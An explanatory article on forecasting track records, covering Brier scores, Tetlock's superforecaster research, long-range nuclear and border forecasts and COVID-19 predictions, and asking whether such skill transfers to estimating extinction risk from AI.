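# Whether forecasting track records from other fields carry over to existential risk from AI

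## What a forecasting track record is, and the two arguments about AI

A forecasting track record is the scored history of someone's forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. Researchers have gathered such records since the 1980s, at first on politics and economics and later on epidemics, new technologies and AI. They have found that some people forecast considerably better than others. It is unclear how much skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to forecasting existential risk from AI, the chance that AI systems wipe out humanity or come close to it.

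This matters partly because people give very different odds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought proven forecasters and subject specialists together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median proven forecaster put it at 0.38%. Some specialists give higher odds. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable", though *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) also quotes his admission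 that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. None of these people has a score for forecasting such an event, because none has happened.

### How forecasts are scored

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the founding work on forecasting track records. In the 1980s he noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about the basic course of the cold war, and he began to collect predictions from them that events could prove right or wrong. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, sums up Tetlock's 2005 book as finding that the specialists were barely more accurate than random guessing. Much of this work was in writing questions that could be scored. The statement that a currency may soon run into trouble is too vague to score, so a forecasting question names a measure and a date: will the currency lose a fifth of its value against the dollar by 31 December? Forecasters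 answer with a probability, and the question resolves when the date arrives.

The usual yardstick is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 in a journal of meteorology. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is certain and wrong every time. Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Paul, answer four questions at the start of a year.

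| Question | Outcome | Ruth | Squared gap | Paul | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the governing party lose the election? | Yes (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Will the central bank raise interest rates? | No (0) | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Will the ceasefire hold until December? | Yes (1) | 60% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Will the new virus reach ten countries? | No (0) | 10% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
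| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.055** | | **0.25** |

Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If Ruth had given the ceasefire 10% instead of 60%, that one question would have scored 0.81 and raised her average to about 0.22, hardly better than Paul's. Exaggerating one's confidence also worsens the expected score. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, and 0.28 by saying 80%.

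Paul's forecasts are useless, and yet in one respect they are flawless. Two of the four events happened, so the events that Paul called 50% likely came about half the time. This match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen is calibration, and it takes no knowledge of which events are likelier than others. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21, and gives nobody a reason to carry an umbrella on one day rather than another. What Ruth has and Paul lacks is discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score mixes the two. Statisticians can take it apart again, into the calibration error, minus a term for discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. (For the rain forecaster that is 0 − 0 + 0.3 × 0.7.)

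Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for the event and for its absence, so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles every figure above. Questions also differ in difficulty, so raw scores are a fair comparison only between people who answered the same ones. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, with an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets 50. The typical top forecaster scores 68.9 and the ordinary human forecast 62.8. As Harford explains, a person would also score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to a list of events that all happened and 31.1% to a list of events that all failed to happen. That is a Brier score of about 0.10, which is much better than guessing but far from perfect.

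### Forecasters, experts and the events in question

Tetlock calls the best performers superforecasters. They are people selected for top accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, mostly the top 2% in a year. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), a paper on human and machine judgment, puts them at 1.5% of a group of volunteers and stresses that measured accuracy alone defines them. Researchers choose domain experts, in contrast, for their knowledge of the subject. AI researchers are domain experts on AI, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of them, cautions that its participants have no known unusual skill at forecasting. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, no data exist on how to weigh these two kinds of expertise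 against each other for advanced AI. Language models drafted that report, and RAND staff checked and revised it.

Good forecasters rely heavily on base rates. A base rate is how often an event has happened in similar past cases, and the set of cases is the reference class. A car insurer might start with all the drivers in a city as the reference class, then narrow it by age and type of car. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still treat the exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Each class gives a different starting estimate, and the data don't show which class is right.

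In the main studies, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means more than 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, uses this threshold both for catastrophes from any cause and for those that AI directly causes. Extinction means that the human population falls below 5,000, so the term covers some outcomes with survivors. A future in which AI systems hold all the power but most people survive would count as neither. Public statements about "P(doom)", the probability of doom, often leave the outcome or the deadline vague, which alone can make two people seem to disagree more than they do.

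### Three steps from past records to AI risk

Transfer is the degree to which accuracy on one kind of question predicts accuracy on another. People already rely on it when they choose whom to believe about catastrophic risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for instance, prefers superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe to domain experts', partly because of track records, though it acknowledges that the evidence is scant. A record in geopolitics supports a forecast of human extinction by 2100 only if skill carries over across three changes, and it could carry over across one but not the next.

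One change is the subject matter, since a person who interprets election polls and diplomatic signals well may not understand how AI systems improve. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, cautions that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily carry over to others. Some of the skill is plausibly general, such as the habits of looking up base rates and changing one's mind in small steps. Finding out how much of it is general requires scores from several fields.

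The horizon, the time between a forecast and the date that decides the question, is also much longer for existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the superforecasters in its tournament as people with a record of accuracy over short time horizons, which in this line of research means up to about two years. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 looks ahead 78 years. Over that period forecasters get almost no feedback to learn from, and unforeseen events can accumulate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because accuracy feedback comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The institute hopes to measure the effect of the horizon directly by comparing the same people's accuracy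 on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, though the 2050 scores are about 25 years away. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports early results on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, on which the superforecasters and the domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

Track records are also harder to extend to events that are rare or have never happened. Suppose Ruth and Paul answer a fifth question, on whether a catastrophe will strike that year. Ruth says 1%, Paul says 0.01%, and no catastrophe occurs. Ruth's squared gap is 0.0001 and Paul's is 0.00000001. Their probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred, which might decide whether a government spends billions on prevention, but the question changes the difference between their five-question averages by only about 0.00002. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent Brier score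 on ordinary questions and still be wildly wrong about very small probabilities, and it would take an enormous number of rare-event questions to find out.

Records from different fields test different parts of this. Geopolitical forecasts made decades ahead provide evidence about accuracy over long horizons. During COVID-19, generalist forecasters made predictions about a subject that few of them had studied and an event with few recent precedents. Old predictions about technology combine a long horizon with a subject close to AI. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date are the closest in subject, but most look no more than a few years ahead, and a new capability is a much more ordinary event than the death of a tenth of humanity.

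### Two arguments against using the records

According to the first argument, AI is too unlike other fields for past records to count. On this view, good forecasters rely on a method rather than a general gift for prediction. They find similar cases, start from the base rate, adjust for the particulars and correct themselves as results come in. The method works only when the future resembles the past. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider the reference classes proposed for AI risk, including the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. They conclude that none is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They imagine a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens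 will land within a year. That record is no reason to think a landing more likely. Recent experience with AI strengthens the argument. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) calls the field a "forecasting anomaly" in which techniques that work elsewhere seem to break down, with top forecasters underestimating progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. If the method misjudges AI over a few months, the argument goes, the people who use it best have no special authority on whether AI will end the human species, and their low odds are no reason to doubt a specialist's higher ones.

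The second argument would discard the specialists' odds as well, because it gives no weight to risk forecasts without a direct record, meaning a record on catastrophes that AI has caused. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: past frequencies, a trusted theory or personal judgment. Car insurers use past frequencies. Asteroid forecasts combine frequencies with theory, since astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the large ones that nobody has seen. AI catastrophe offers neither, which leaves personal judgment, and the only reason to trust a stranger's unexplained judgment is a history of being right about the same sort of thing. Nobody has such a history for AI catastrophe, and for extinction nobody ever will. Tetlock's method of setting a deadline and waiting is, as Harford notes, "not wholly satisfactory"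 when the prediction is that everyone will die. Forecasters also disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. The journalist Shendruk (2026) complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a percentage makes a claim with no data behind it seem scientific. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions. They object to using them for public policy, because they think a government that wants to restrict, say, the open release of AI models owes the people affected a reason that they can examine, and a forecaster's probability is not such a reason, whether it is 10% or a better forecaster's 0.38%.

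## Geopolitics: forecasts of months, years and decades

Most general claims about forecasting skill rest on studies of world politics. The forecasts in these studies reached up to five years ahead in Tetlock's first project, mostly months ahead in the tournament that produced the superforecasters, and up to 25 years ahead in a small exercise that nobody could score in full until 2022.

### Expert Political Judgment

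For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock recruited some 280 volunteers whose work involved forecasting to some degree. According to an essay in the web magazine Cato Unbound, they were anonymous and included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They made about 28,000 predictions on topics such as changes of leader, government policy and economic indicators, both inside and outside their own fields. Most of the questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead.

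The experts did little better than random guessing and had trouble beating simple rules, such as assuming that leaders and policies will keep changing as often as they did in the past. This led to the joke that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock thinks people have taken the joke too far. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says that subject-matter experts are not useless but that they know less than they think on some kinds of question.

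The specialists failed to beat a group the book calls "dilettantes". *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research, points out that these were experts with doctorates answering questions outside their own field, rather than amateurs. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. So specialist knowledge added little to what a highly educated person who follows the news already had, which is a narrower finding than the joke suggests. Tetlock had not picked anyone for proven accuracy either, so the book cannot show whether good forecasters beat experts.

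The better forecasters differed from the worse ones mainly in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small ones. Hedgehogs explained most events with a single theory and were very sure of their conclusions. Foxes drew on several theories, doubted themselves more and were more accurate. Collins's *Why prediction is pointless* quotes Tetlock's observation in the book that most people dislike ambiguity and that hedgehogs dislike it most of all.

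### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament to find better ways of forecasting geopolitical events. Five university-based teams had to submit a probability for each open question every day, by any method they liked. There were more than 500 questions over the four years, according to Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*. One was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won so clearly that the other four teams were out after the second year. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 86.2% of the project's daily forecasts were on the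 right side of 50%. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the questions had an obvious answer.

At the end of each season the project ranked its forecasters by Brier score, named the top 2% superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that most of them stayed in the top 2%. If luck had got them there, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year.

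This is strong evidence that the skill is real and lasts for years. It is weaker evidence about what selection achieves by itself, because people who were named superforecasters also began working with other excellent forecasters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* describes them as more likely than other participants to share news and ask their teammates questions. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) therefore concludes only that skill explains at least part of their accuracy. The superforecasters came from fields including law, pharmacy, photography and computer science. All had a degree and about two thirds had a postgraduate one, but none was an expert on the subject matter, because the questions covered too many topics for anyone to master.

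The project also ran experiments inside the tournament. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. Both training and teamwork made people more accurate. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) cites gains of 8–12% from training and 25–40% from selecting superforecasters, both on short-range questions.

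*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) links forecasters' accuracy to their cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, as well as to how long they spent on a question and how often they updated their answer. No single trait predicts accuracy well. The correlation between intelligence and accuracy, for instance, was only 0.23. A statistical model that combines the traits and working conditions has a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy and accounts for about two fifths of the differences between forecasters. Most of these traits would presumably help on any subject, but political knowledge would be little use for judging how fast AI systems improve.

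The project's very best forecasts came from no individual. They came from algorithms that combined many people's answers, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. The algorithms then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. This last step, called extremising, makes sense when people know different things. If a hundred people each say 70%, for partly different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons would probably be surer than 70%. A simple version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant a greater than 1:

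log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × log(p / (1 − p))

With a = 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes about 84%. How forecasts are combined makes a large difference. In an experiment reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, more than 2,400 participants forecast 261 events. They either traded on outcomes in prediction markets, where the price serves as the forecast, or stated probabilities in polls. The markets beat the plain average of the polls, but Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* explains that the polls could beat the markets with better aggregation.

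Forecasters showed all of this skill over short horizons. IARPA needed questions that would resolve soon enough to be scored within a season. In the third year, the questions that researchers later used to compare the project with intelligence analysts opened and closed within about nine months. A forecast made in 2022 for 2100 covers a period about a hundred times as long.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

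The tournament's best-known result is that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts could see classified information. The evidence for this is much weaker than its fame suggests. If true, it would mean that general forecasting skill matters more than expertise and access to classified information combined, which would be a good reason to prefer superforecasters to specialists in other fields.

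The figure appeared in November 2013 in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, whose source was an unnamed participant in the project. Later writers, including Mellers and colleagues in their 2017 paper, attributed it to a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA. But Goldstein's data ran from August 2013 to May 2014, so most of his questions were still open when the column came out. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, write in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that they do not know what Ignatius saw.

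Goldstein and colleagues compared two crowds on 139 questions. The first was intelligence staff, who traded play points on an internal prediction market. The market's average Brier score was 0.23. The second was forecasters polled by the Good Judgment project, whose forecasts were weighted, combined and extremised by an algorithm called "all surveys logit". The algorithm scored 0.15, which is 34.7% better. But the polls included both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, so the study contains no score for superforecasters alone. The researchers also chose this algorithm after seeing how a number of algorithms had performed, although several others came within 2% of it.

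Most of the advantage disappeared when Leech and Yagudin looked at closer like-for-like comparisons. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. So the algorithm could account for part of the 34.7%, and perhaps most of it. Nobody ran the obvious test of polling the analysts and feeding their answers into the same algorithm. Other possible explanations are that the volunteers received a small payment and that people who handle secrets may trust secret information too much.

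Good Judgment has corrected the wording on its website, but it also argues indirectly that the superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts' market. The algorithm beat that market in the third year, and in the fourth year the company found no statistically significant difference between the algorithm and a market made up of superforecasters. The argument is reasonable but inconclusive, because the two comparisons used different questions in different years, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that two methods are equally good.

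Even a clear win would be weak evidence about experts. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that the analysts who used the market were self-selected and not typical. Christian Ruhl, who has written on forecasting for governments, adds in a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review that nobody knows whether the analysts forecast only within their own subjects. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been betting on the rouble.

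Analysts' written reports are harder still to score, because they tend to use phrases such as "the probability is high". Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had five other analysts convert such reports into numbers and found the market more accurate than the reports. But Mandel pointed out that the reports appeared more accurate when the readers were themselves better forecasters. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and the correlation between their own accuracy and the accuracy they credited to the reports was 0.98. A Canadian study of intelligence forecasts was more favorable to analysts, and Policy Options describes its verdict as cautious optimism.

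Leech and Yagudin are almost certain that good forecasters beat the general public, and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies that compare good forecasters with experts, and they think expertise may help more in complex fields such as machine learning.

### Beyond five years

*Expert Political Judgment* had no data bearing directly on forecasts more than five years ahead, according to a 2023 paper by Tetlock and colleagues. It is still usually cited as the source of the common claim that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance after about five years. The project found that accuracy was lower for more distant events, and that the rate of decline varied with the region, the period and the kind of question, but its main questions stopped at five years. Old long-range forecasts are little help because many are too vague to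 score, as a review by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving explains.

Better data come from two side exercises in Tetlock's original project. In 1988 he asked 13 people to judge whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare a nuclear arsenal, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people, who also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers chose these subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, since slow changes with known causes might be neither hopeless to predict, like who will be president in 25 years, nor too easy, like whether Iceland will build a bomb. The forecasters had roughly a minute per country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points.

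By 2022 India, Pakistan and North Korea had become declared nuclear powers. Nine of the 40 border changes in the questions had happened, including changes between Russia and Ukraine and the secession of part of Sudan. The table gives Brier scores for people who had studied the subject professionally and for the rest, who were also well educated. It compares both groups with a rule that always predicts no change and a rule that always predicts the rate at which the events turned out to happen. The second rule has an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known those rates in advance.

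| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons: share of events that happened** | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Always state the true frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Borders: share of events that happened** | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Always predict no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
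| Always state the true frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell with time but was still well above chance after 25 years, where chance is the Brier score of 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. On nuclear weapons, the experts had a clear advantage. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, measures discrimination as the chance that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen event that happened above one that did not. The experts hardly got worse at longer range, going from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the non-experts went from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the experts had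 no advantage, and both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

The nuclear experts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons slightly, but by less than the non-experts did. When the experts put a country's chances of acquiring nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. These results did not support the researchers' suspicion that experts would exaggerate the dangers of their own subject because alarm makes a field look important. People suspect the same of AI researchers who warn of extinction.

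Two commentators offer explanations for why expertise helped in forecasting nuclear weapons but not border changes. Poast, a political scientist, suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that nuclear programmes are technical enough for outsiders to misread the news about them, and in particular to underestimate how hard a bomb is to build. Border disputes are more common and take less technical knowledge to follow. Daniel Treisman argues that expertise helps only where causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone knows them. Borders change for many different local reasons, whereas a bomb has a short list of requirements.

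Etel Solingen, the third commentator, thinks the non-experts relied too heavily on the theory that any state able to build nuclear weapons will eventually do so if it has dangerous neighbours. The data weakly support this. Eight countries met the theory's conditions but never declared a bomb, and the non-experts gave six of them higher odds than the experts did. For example, they put Taiwan at 7%, compared with the experts' 1%, and Iraq at 49%, compared with 37%.

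This evidence is limited and fragile. Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons, and the scores count Pakistan and North Korea twice because both groups answered questions about them. The 5-, 10- and 25-year answers also overlap, since a country that tests a bomb in year eight counts at both 10 and 25 years. There are therefore far fewer independent results than the 126 data points in the statistical tests. About 65% of all answers were zero, partly because the scale had nothing between 0 and 10%.

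A sceptic can also object that the researchers chose easy questions in a quiet period. Tetlock and colleagues concede this but reply that the experts kept their lead on the harder cases. However, their narrowest test includes only the three countries that did go nuclear, so anyone who gives higher probabilities scores better. The versions that add Iran, and then Iraq, Syria and Libya, are better evidence because they also penalise false alarms.

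The experts' lead also depends slightly on how history happened to go. They gave Iran 52%, and it came close. If the researchers suppose that Iran did declare a bomb, the lead grows slightly. If they suppose that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya did too, it shrinks but does not disappear. Poast has a different objection, that forecasts shouldn't be scored on a bare yes or no. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer forecast that Europe would become unstable again if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so a tournament would have marked him wrong even though the condition of his forecast was never met.

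### How far the skill carries over

The step from one subject to another has the most evidence behind it. Superforecasters did well on subjects from elections to currencies without being experts in them, so their skill carries over between topics within world affairs. In a 2017 paper, Mellers and colleagues went beyond world affairs and gave superforecasters laboratory tasks. The first of two surveys had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186, respectively.

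Some of the tasks were textbook problems in probability. One asked for the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram, given that 1% of women in her group have it, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. The right method weighs the true positives against all the positives:

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.08

The answer is about 8%. Most people expect a much higher figure because they forget how rare the disease is. Forty per cent of the superforecasters got the answer right, against 18% of the regular forecasters and 11% of the students. On an easier problem about HIV tests, the figures were 78%, 49% and 44%. Superforecasters also used phrases such as "almost certain" more precisely, and they came first or tied for first on every kind of task. A combined score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46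 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second.

This suggests that superforecasters reason well in general. It does not show that they can forecast well in a field they do not know, because none of the tasks asked them to forecast anything that the researchers then scored. The comparison was also not quite even, because the regular forecasters had worked alone and had received no training in probability, and such training must matter for problems like the mammogram. More than half of the superforecasters still got that problem wrong, and they were about as far off as everyone else who got it wrong.

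The record is thinnest at the longer horizon. Nobody has scored superforecasters on political questions 25 years ahead, because the first superforecasters were identified only in the 2010s. The people in the 1988 and 1997 exercises were specialists and educated generalists. Their results suggest that forecasters who are more accurate at first lose accuracy more slowly, which would make a short record some guide to accuracy over longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues extend the accuracy curves beyond the data. On borders, everyone's projected error reaches a coin-flipper's just after 50 years, while the nuclear experts are projected to do better than a coin-flipper for a century. But the curves rest on three horizons, and it is easy to do better than a coin-flipper on rare events. Someone who had ruled out any new nuclear-armed state would have had an error score of 0.12 over 25 years, about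 half the coin-flipper's 0.25.

Forecasts about nuclear war are the most instructive ones on events that have never or almost never happened. In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The experts on proliferation gave 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack took place, so the experts scored better. For the next 100 years, however, the two groups gave nearly the same answer, 40% and 42%, so choosing between them makes little difference to the forecast for 2097.

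The short and long forecasts should also fit together. If the risk in each period is f and stays constant, the risk over T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

By this formula, a risk of 5% per decade comes to about 40% over a century, matching the experts' estimate. A risk of 13% per decade comes to about 75%, far above the others' 42%. Averages hide much variation between people, and some may believe that the danger will fade. But most forecasters in the study raised their estimates less than the formula implies as the period grew. Anyone who does the same with AI risk will give figures for 2100 that are too low given their own figures for 2030.

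The experts' lead on nuclear war also depends on a single outcome. If someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average Brier score on these questions would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, reversing the ranking. A quarter of a century without nuclear use doesn't show whether the experts judged the risk better or were lucky. Tetlock and colleagues conclude more generally that one shock will discredit the best forecasters whenever they took a danger less seriously than everyone else did. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the superforecasters took AI less seriously than the specialists did, so an AI catastrophe would damage the superforecasters' record more.

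Nassim Taleb and colleagues have accused the superforecasting researchers of pretending that "sports-like tournaments" can measure extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that this was never the aim. For catastrophes, the long-range study recommends the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(p) when an event to which they assigned probability p happens. If a catastrophe strikes, someone who gave it 1% scores 4.6 and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 6.9, while their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.98 and 0.998). In any year without a catastrophe, their logarithmic scores differ by less than 0.01.

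## Pandemics: forecasts during and after COVID-19

COVID-19 was an unfamiliar and fast-growing threat, and researchers collected forecasts about it early enough to score them. Unlike the nuclear attack that Tetlock asked about in 1997, the pandemic happened. It killed millions of people, though far too few to count as a catastrophe in the AI studies.

### Growth rates and human reactions

On 28 January 2020, the superforecasters' company opened a question on its public website, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020). Forecasters had to predict the World Health Organization's count on 20 March. The count was 2,798 when the question opened, and the correct answer turned out to be the highest of the five options, "more than 200,000". According to the Winton Centre's *New blog*, a group of superforecasters gave that outcome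 a 3% chance on 20 February and saw no reason to change their minds two weeks later.

*'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020), a TIME article, presents much the same forecast as a success. The superforecasters had predicted in early February that the count would be between 100,000 and 200,000. Although it passed 200,000 only a day before the deadline, a forecaster who gave that outcome 3% had almost ruled it out. The logarithmic penalty for that forecast is 3.5, compared with 0.7 for a forecast of 50%.

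The mistake is easy to make when something grows exponentially. The count had to grow by an average of about 8.6% a day to go from 2,798 cases to 200,000 in the 52 days to 19 March. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted by assuming slightly slower or faster growth.

| Assumed daily growth | After 10 days | After 30 days | After 52 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,500 | 21,000 | 94,000 |
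| 8.6% | 6,400 | 33,000 | 204,000 |
| 10% | 7,300 | 49,000 | 397,000 |

If the true growth rate is g and the forecaster assumes g′, then after t days

forecast / outcome = ((1 + g′) / (1 + g))^t

The forecaster who assumes 7% growth underestimates cases by 14% after ten days and by 54% after 52. In practice, growth rates also change from week to week, and reported cases depend on how many people get tested and what counts as a case. The WHO changed its case definition while this question was open.

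People also react to forecasts, which can make a useful warning look like a bad forecast. If a model predicts that hospitals will overflow, the government may close schools, and the hospitals may then cope. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) lists this feedback among the main difficulties of epidemic forecasting. A warning about AI that led to effective precautions would look like a false alarm for the same reason.

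One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast under each policy. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, did this with American infectious disease modellers for three states. The modellers expected Texas to have 1,358 new cases a day in mid-June 2020 if it kept lifting restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas reopened its shops, and the first forecast was off by 23% and the second by 54%. In all three states, the forecast for the policy closer to what the state did was more accurate. But someone still has to judge which policy was closer. The researchers counted Georgia as not loosening restrictions because it extended stay-at-home orders for people at high risk, although they had picked it as a state that was already reopening.

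### Experts and the public in 2020

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public. Participants estimated four quantities for the end of the year and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. On average, three of a perfectly calibrated person's four ranges would contain the true figure.

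| | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that held the outcome | Public's ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

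The experts averaged 1.8 ranges out of four and the public 0.5. Even the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test averaged 0.7. So expertise helped a great deal, but the experts were still far too confident.

The study defined experts loosely, recruiting statisticians, clinicians, modellers and others through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists. Three of the four outcomes are themselves estimates based on one research group's figures for the fatality rate. The study also compared experts with the general public, not with people who have a record of accuracy, and Recchia and colleagues explicitly declined to conclude that experts would beat practised forecasters.

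Experts do not always underestimate epidemics, since published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak were mostly too high. Only 37% of them came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of seven "best case" scenarios were too pessimistic.

McAndrew and Reich surveyed a more specialised group of 41 modellers. They ran 13 weekly surveys from February to May 2020, with about 19 modellers answering each one, and averaged the answers into one forecast. In the first four weeks, the forecast of cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. Over the next nine weeks the average error was 2.5%, though high and low misses cancel out in that figure. The modellers had begun to receive feedback on their earlier forecasts by then, but growth in cases had also slowed, which made the task easier.

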